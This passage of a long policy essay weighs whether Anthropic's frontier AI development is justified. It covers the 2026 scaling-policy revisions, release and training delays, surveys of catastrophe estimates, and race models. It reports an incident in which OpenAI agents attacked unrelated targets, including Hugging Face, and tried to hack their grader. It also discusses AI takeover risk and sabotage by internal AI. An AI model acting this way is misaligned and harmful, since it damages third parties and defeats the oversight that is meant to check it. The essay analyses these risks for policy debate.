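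Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by leading, Anthropic draws its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even the best practices on offer are badly inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can also set an example. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but says the effect is weaker when a company is behind. If it is only somewhat weaker, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep most of the benefit, so the argument would support being at the frontier but not leading it.

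### Possible, probable, or safer than the alternative

In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that he believes safe AI is possible, and promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That safe AI is possible is a much weaker condition than premise 2, which is that it is probable. The race to the top depends on a third condition, that the world is safer with Anthropic building AI than without it.

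| Chance of a safe outcome if the company builds | Chance if it abstains and rivals build | Possible? | Probable? | Safer than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80% | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taken literally, Amodei's promise would not require Anthropic to stop in any of these rows. In the second row, safe AI would still be possible, even though Anthropic would almost certainly cause a catastrophe and make the world more dangerous than if it had stayed out.

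Amodei probably means something stronger. He says in the same essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and nobody who put the odds of safe AI at 5 per cent would write that. His promise to stop if safety proves impossible is close to Anthropic's 2023 position that nobody should build very advanced AI if alignment proved unsolvable. But in 2023 the company also considered halting in the near-pessimistic case, where safety is possible but nobody has achieved it yet. The promise does not cover that case, even though stopping then could do a great deal of good.

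A promise like this is hard to hold anyone to, because no particular test result or accident would show that safe AI is impossible. A company can treat every failure as a fault to repair before the next model. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that Anthropic can build AI safely, and does not explain how the company would find out if it couldn't. Anthropic has partly answered this by publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and by letting evaluators from the nonprofit METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. Outside reviewers may well find evidence that the company is wrong, but Anthropic has not said what finding would make it stop.

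### What the 2026 policy dropped

Anthropic's commitment used to be more definite. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for instance, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2, in October 2024, loosened the rules about testing and about which safeguards would count, but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones.

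Anthropic gave up this unconditional limit on absolute risk in version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. The policy now has one list of measures that the company plans to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour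 systematically, attack its own safeguards and publish the findings. It could do all of this and still have no strong argument that the system is safe. The company acknowledges that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but it thought the scenario likely enough to prepare for.

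In the announcement, Anthropic gave three more practical reasons. First, tests were not yet good enough to show whether a model had crossed a danger level. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. A RAND Corporation study had found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

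Anthropic said, fairly, that defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet would have betrayed the purpose of the policy. But the old policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not build the safeguards it once thought necessary, and the pause was meant for exactly this difficulty. Anthropic therefore has to argue that a pause would have made the world less safe, which depends on whether it is right about its rivals.

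### How the new policy treats risk

Version 3 still requires the company to report absolute risk. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger remaining after its safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make the company's own contribution look small. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a version of the comparison between G and L without numbers.

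If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If Anthropic's small share of the risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, must also approve the report.

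These are useful checks, but the definition behind them is generous to Anthropic. The company defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems add relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That wording treats the rivals' risk as fixed, whereas under the race-to-the-top argument Anthropic's conduct changes what rivals do. Rivals that copy its good practices may also copy its decision to stop promising a pause, or hurry their own models in response to its next one. A Risk Report that counts Anthropic's good influence on rivals but treats the rest of their behaviour as unavoidable will make the company's contribution look better than it is.

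Under the policy, Anthropic will also wait for safety in conditions that fit the general threshold fairly well. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. This resembles the case where r is low. If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them, which resembles a high b. If a rival only introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

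That leaves out the situation that worries people most, a careless rival close behind. In that case, r is high, b is low, the threshold is at its lowest, and the policy contains no commitment to delay. Even a leading company may end its delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since Anthropic's leaders say American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, this exception covers most of the situations they expect.

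Anthropic revised the policy several more times in 2026, reaching version 3.4 in July. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. It already had this freedom, as any company does without a policy.

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said that their safeguards might depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said that some protections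 benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether they did.

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of the three because it keeps the ordinary standard in place until a rival breaks it, whereas Anthropic changed its standard in advance. But when Anthropic relies on what rivals are doing, it has to meet more public requirements than OpenAI's clause imposes, including an account of the benefits and its board's approval.

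Mowshowitz's more general complaint is that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. One of his examples is Amodei's promise in September to give evaluators desks, badges and access like that of employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Amodei answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. On the safety policy, the company says it always intended the document to change.

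Both answers are partly persuasive, and changing a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after 29 months, before any rival had put it in the position it feared. Anyone deciding how much to rely on Amodei's newer, vaguer promise to stop should consider that.

### How much the company has slowed

Amodei's view of slowing down has changed a good deal since 2023. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. Models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had plenty to study.

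Two developments persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, an early form of recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

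He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this commitment lets other people check what the company does but does not slow it down.

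Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had kept releasing models in the preceding months. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, and was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

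Holding back a release helps most against misuse by customers. It helps less against loss of control, because a company can keep using the model internally, and Anthropic, in its own policy, treats AI inside the developers as the most likely near-term source of sabotage. The smallest of the new measures is therefore in some ways the most relevant. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

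In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14-day waiting period almost absurd. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress ceased during each waiting period, the total delay would be only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

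Amodei's own figures strengthen the criticism. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. On Häggström's assumptions, the proposed law would produce a delay of 360 to 540 days, or about 1 to 1.5 years. Anthropic's voluntary wait plus the six-week training delay comes to 126 days, about a third of a year.

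METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the company stopped this work for four months of the coming year, the other eight months at that pace would still produce about as much progress as sixteen months at the old one.

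Amodei defended the six-week delay as "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He described the 14-day wait as a first small step and an experiment. He gave no fixed end date for the training delay, which Anthropic will extend if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

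Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone because Anthropic could lose its lead. If it is three months ahead, a single 90-day wait could use up the whole lead, and a second would put it behind. For someone who believes in the race to the top, that is a real loss of influence. Häggström replies that Anthropic need not choose between these small delays and full speed, because it could abandon the project. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do. Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on such a course, so their first disagreement is about s, and their disagreement about duty comes after it.

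### If nobody can prove that AI is safe

A company could avoid much of this argument by proving that its systems are safe. But in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that if very capable AI arrives soon, developers are unlikely to have the methods to show that the risk is very low, or to slow down for long enough to find them.

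Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the more responsible companies probably should not halt alone for that reason. In the formula, failing to prove that s is close to 100 per cent does not show that s is below b. A developer with a 70 per cent chance of building safe AI cannot make a high-assurance case, but if its rivals are certain to build and have a 60 per cent chance, its withdrawal lowers the chance of safe AI by ten percentage points.

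This is the most favourable account of what Anthropic did in version 3, when it kept the strong safety argument as a standard for the industry but stopped promising to meet it alone. But a developer that goes ahead on these grounds is relying on its rivals being worse, and has to support that claim with evidence about them. It can tell the public that the alternative is more dangerous, but not that its own AI is safe.

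## The Coxon resignation and the estimates of catastrophe

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought this kind of reasoning wasn't good enough. He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though many executives choose milder words when they talk to the press.

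Coxon objected to private companies making such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He believes that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In his thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* printed almost in full, he wrote that anyone trying to solve alignment quickly should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

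Because that standard depends on the alternatives, a company that put its chance of a safe outcome at 90 per cent would still fail it if the company had not ruled out a coordinated pause that might do better. Coxon was optimistic about coordination because he thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more workable.

Two Anthropic researchers backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. The Next Web explained that the figure was Hubinger's own, but a list of key facts in The Korea Times attributed it to Anthropic.

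According to TheWrap (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers". The belief about racing combines premise 3 with the unstated premise that rivals would be less safe. Commercial incentives explain why a company builds AI but don't give anybody else a reason to want it to. If a company would keep building for the money even when s was below b, its safety argument would have no effect on the decision.

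### What an overall probability leaves out

A few days later, in the CNN interview in which he objected that a fixed percentage hides the choice of path, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also said there was some chance of things going wrong and that it was "not all that high", which is still an overall estimate, though without a number. According to NDTV, he added that going too slowly would also make the danger very high, by leaving the wrong people in charge of the technology.

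Amodei is right that an overall probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is the wrong number to use in the argument about rivals. Suppose rivals are certain to build, and an observer thinks a company is equally likely to stay in the race or leave it. If the chance of a safe outcome is 90 per cent with the company and 70 per cent without it, the observer's p(doom) is 20 per cent. If those chances are reversed, p(doom) is still 20 per cent. The company should build in the first case and stop in the second, but nobody could tell from p(doom) alone which case applied.

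An overall probability is more useful for premise 2, but it still needs adjusting because it usually counts futures in which nobody builds advanced AI as futures without an AI catastrophe. Somebody who thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming advanced enough to cause a catastrophe this century, and a 5 per cent chance of causing one, thinks the risk is 10 per cent if AI becomes that advanced. Nearly all published estimates are overall probabilities of this kind.

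### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to catastrophe as defined here. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

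Grace and colleagues asked other respondents slightly different questions. For the same outcome within the next 100 years, the median estimate was again 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4. For the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 19.4. Estimates should not be higher for loss of control, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

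The survey also came close to testing premise 2 directly. About 68 per cent of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to have good long-run outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Grace and colleagues warned that their respondents, though experts in AI, had no unusual skill at forecasting. Only 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part. As a group, the respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The blog Noahpinion noted that it took about three, with AI having solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026.

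*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts judging the arguments about AI risk also had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the larger survey, people who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. This might mean that the arguments are convincing, or just that worried people spend more time thinking about the risks.

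Who is asked can affect the estimate more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that used a version of the first question above with the word "unimpeded" added. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and two years of rapid progress had passed since the researchers answered.

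*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) surveyed 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers. But the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence, and a developer can't settle the matter by asking its own model.

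### Forecasters against experts

To improve on surveys, a tournament in 2022 had participants exchange arguments for four months, with prizes for persuasive ones. The participants were 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters and 3 per cent among the AI experts.

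The participants also estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. This outcome is milder than catastrophe, and the medians were higher, at 2.13 and 12 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's mind much. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence for what they already thought, since nobody would find out for decades who had been right.

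Some of the optimism reflected doubt that advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. These higher figures are more relevant to a company that intends to build AGI.

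By 2025, some of the short-range forecasts could be checked. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

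That is a good reason to distrust the part of their estimates that depended on AI arriving slowly, but it is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous once it arrived. Across all the questions it could check, the institute found no correlation between accuracy and views about long-term risk, so the record does not show which side to believe about extinction.

A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, deals with Amodei's complaint better than most. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts to consider slow and rapid progress separately. The experts again estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period. The median estimate for 2100 was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists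 agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

### Paul Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano's estimate also depends on the path taken, and it is much higher. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, ran safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events on Earth as humans do now, and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

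Christiano said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the true probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to be that reckless. He still thought the risk would be exceptionally high with realistic policy responses, but he gave no figure for that case.

A 50% chance just fails a test of "more likely than not". A developer only slightly more careful than the one Christiano described might pass it, yet Christiano thinks the industry should probably slow down now. These positions are consistent because a company with better than even odds may still be able to improve them by waiting.

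### Nearly every estimate passes

The main estimates differ in what they predict, by when, and on what assumption.

| Source of estimate | Event | Time span | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None given | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
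| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 follow-up | Human extinction | By 2100 | AGI exists by 2070 | Median 6% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
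| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | None | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | None given | AI built as fast and easily as possible | About 50% |

Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the 2022 experts' 3 per cent covers almost eighty, so those two are further apart than they look. The rows measure different outcomes, which is another reason not to compare them directly. If AI ruled the world but most people survived, Christiano would count that as a takeover, but a superforecaster would not count it as extinction.

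An even-odds rule makes nearly all these differences irrelevant. Every figure in the table except Christiano's is compatible with better than even odds of avoiding the event. The exceptions outside the table are mostly individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, Yudkowsky at over 95 per cent and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at over 80 per cent. A company that adopted the rule could therefore accept almost any of the main published estimates and keep building.

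It could even use the estimates of people who want it to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a worldwide halt, and supports its case with estimates of 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei and 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. Both estimates imply at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Anyone who cites them as grounds for a halt must either require a chance of safety well above 50 per cent before going ahead, or think that waiting would improve the odds.

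The numbers matter more when the threshold is higher. If the researchers' answers to the first question are treated as estimates of the risk of building, their median passes the 90 per cent threshold that applies when L = 9G and nobody else would build, but their mean fails. Somebody who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, while somebody who suspects that the highest answers were careless should prefer the median. The decision would therefore depend on the choice between mean and median, which has nothing to do with AI. At a threshold of 99.9 per cent, the choice makes no difference because every figure in the table fails, including the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

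### How much weight the estimates can bear

Before giving his own figure, Christiano said that any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model and no class of similar events to consult. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no record of any species building something more intelligent than itself.

Forecasters have an answer to the complaint that a unique event can't have a probability. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports the view that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it counts as unique depends on which events one compares it with. The paper describes ways to make forecasts of unique political events more accurate, including better forecasters and better statistics. However, forecasters can learn from predicting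 elections because they soon find out the results, but they can't learn this way from predicting extinction.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reports that estimates tend to drift towards 50 per cent, so people overestimate unlikely events. This is partly because a guess about an event with a 1 per cent chance can be too low by at most one point but too high by up to 99. If 90 people in a group of 100 answer 1 per cent and the other ten answer 50 because they have no idea, the group's mean is 5.9 per cent, almost six times what most of its members believe.

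The form of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which it changed college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of long odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers might vary less, but a much smaller effect could still turn an estimate of 5 per cent into 0.5 per cent.

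Some evidence, however, suggests that people can learn to tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied geopolitical forecasts, found that forecasters gained most from being precise when the probabilities were very small, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. But his forecasters were answering questions whose outcomes became known, an advantage that people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe don't have.

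The estimates are probably good enough to show that informed people do not regard the risk as negligible. They are much less useful for distinguishing a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one, and that difference decides whether a developer passes a safety threshold set between 90 and 99 per cent. A 50 per cent threshold requires less precise forecasts, but only because it would allow a company to proceed at either figure.

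The people with the best access to unreleased models also have a stake in how the danger is judged. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics say companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to invite regulation that would protect the leading companies. That theory fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing more to gain from raising its valuation.

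Self-interest can also push estimates down. People who want to keep building have a reason to believe the risk is acceptable, and Coxon says executives sound calmer in public than in private. It is therefore hard to say which way self-interest distorts a company's p(doom), though it plainly lowers the baseline estimate.

### The case against p(doom)

Some critics would discard numerical estimates altogether. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe say they are sceptical of the whole discussion. They want people to examine the steps by which AI might cause a disaster and the assumptions behind claims that only seem precise.

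They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They discuss a RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war might kill billions. The tournament results support the point, since the AI experts thought a disaster killing a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as one leaving fewer than 5,000 people.

The essay is less convincing about loss of control. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and notes that OpenAI had disabled its standard safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Hubinger also thinks present models pose little risk, but his estimate is about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. The safety of today's products isn't enough to judge that risk.

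The usual reply to people who reject p(doom) is that a decision made without an estimate still assumes one. Suppose a company says that no meaningful probability exists and goes on building. If it has no rivals and thinks L = 9G, its decision makes sense only if the risk is below 10 per cent. If rivals are certain to build, its decision makes sense only if it is safer than they are. Declining to give a number makes the company's assumption harder to criticise.

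This reply is right about companies that justify themselves by weighing expected benefits against harms. Even then, the decision reveals only a limit on the risk. The reply also doesn't apply to someone who follows a different rule, such as refusing to impose any serious risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it.

Many useful decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose again that L = 9G, and that a developer that is going to build can remove a tenth of the risk with a safeguard that sacrifices a thousandth of G. The safeguard is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1 per cent. The superforecasters and Christiano could all agree to that, and so could critics of p(doom) who accept that some risk exists.

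Deciding whether to build at all is harder, and a company that relies on premise 3 needs an estimate that these surveys did not ask for. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts to compare slow progress with rapid progress. It could also ask them to compare a world in which Anthropic keeps building with one in which Anthropic stops.

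## Models of a race in which every developer reasons this way

Economists and philosophers have modelled how one company's decision to build changes what the others do. Their models are relevant because the real companies seem to reason alike. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) writes in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the world would be best off if their own company won, and that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. If all three apply the test s > b with those beliefs, all three build.

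### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to AGI. Each firm decides once how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Spreading the same resources over more firms makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe if somebody builds it, because a larger share of those resources goes to speed. One reason for this shift is that a firm's own caution matters only if it wins. Each firm wins half the time in a race between two equal firms but only a tenth of the time in a race among ten, while the temptation to get ahead remains.

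Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every firm whether or not it raced, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, and losing to a rival is worth −75. With five equal firms, racing is worth −65 on average, and standing aside while the others race is worth −75. Every firm therefore races, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

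Firms in this example race only for the prize, since catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. Outsiders can't easily tell such a firm from one that wrongly believes it is safer than its rivals, because both behave the same way.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

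All the firms in the model can end up better off if one of them promises to go slowly and spend more on safety, and its competitors believe it. The competitors should then slow down too, presumably because they give up less by being careful when a rival is not about to overtake them. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause 29 months after making it, and a competitor that had expected this would have had little reason to slow down.

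A rule that binds every developer does not depend on trust in this way, which may explain why companies that race also ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says they need not be acting out of public spirit, since shared limits relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. The economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety first, because it could make private firms more cautious. Their model therefore does not imply that every new entrant makes things worse.

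### Distrust and information

Developers can also race without caring about money, if they distrust each other enough. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each of which has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, which is an extreme version of the distrust Cowen describes.

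Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as μ rises, because when skill matters more, teams gain less by cutting corners. The formulas give these risks for μ = 1:

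| Enmity | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' progress raises the risk because a leader who can see that a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. When there are two teams, halving the enmity between them reduces the risk more than secrecy does. Secrecy is also hard to combine with the trust that would reduce enmity.

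If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and weak ones take the risks. Adding teams still generally raises the risk, but it can lower it slightly if the technology rewards skill much more than haste. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. With μ = 4, it lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win a crowded race.

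### When fear of catastrophe stops the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether fear of catastrophe alone could stop two rivals from racing. They are mostly at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence. The rivals in their model are states, but the same reasoning could apply to two companies. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows the state down. The race ends when one of them builds superintelligence.

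Four quantities affect the choice: the capability gap between the leader and the laggard; the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing; the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely; and technological uncertainty, which makes a lead in capability less decisive.

Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four situations. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each is willing to pause if the other does, but will race if the other races. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

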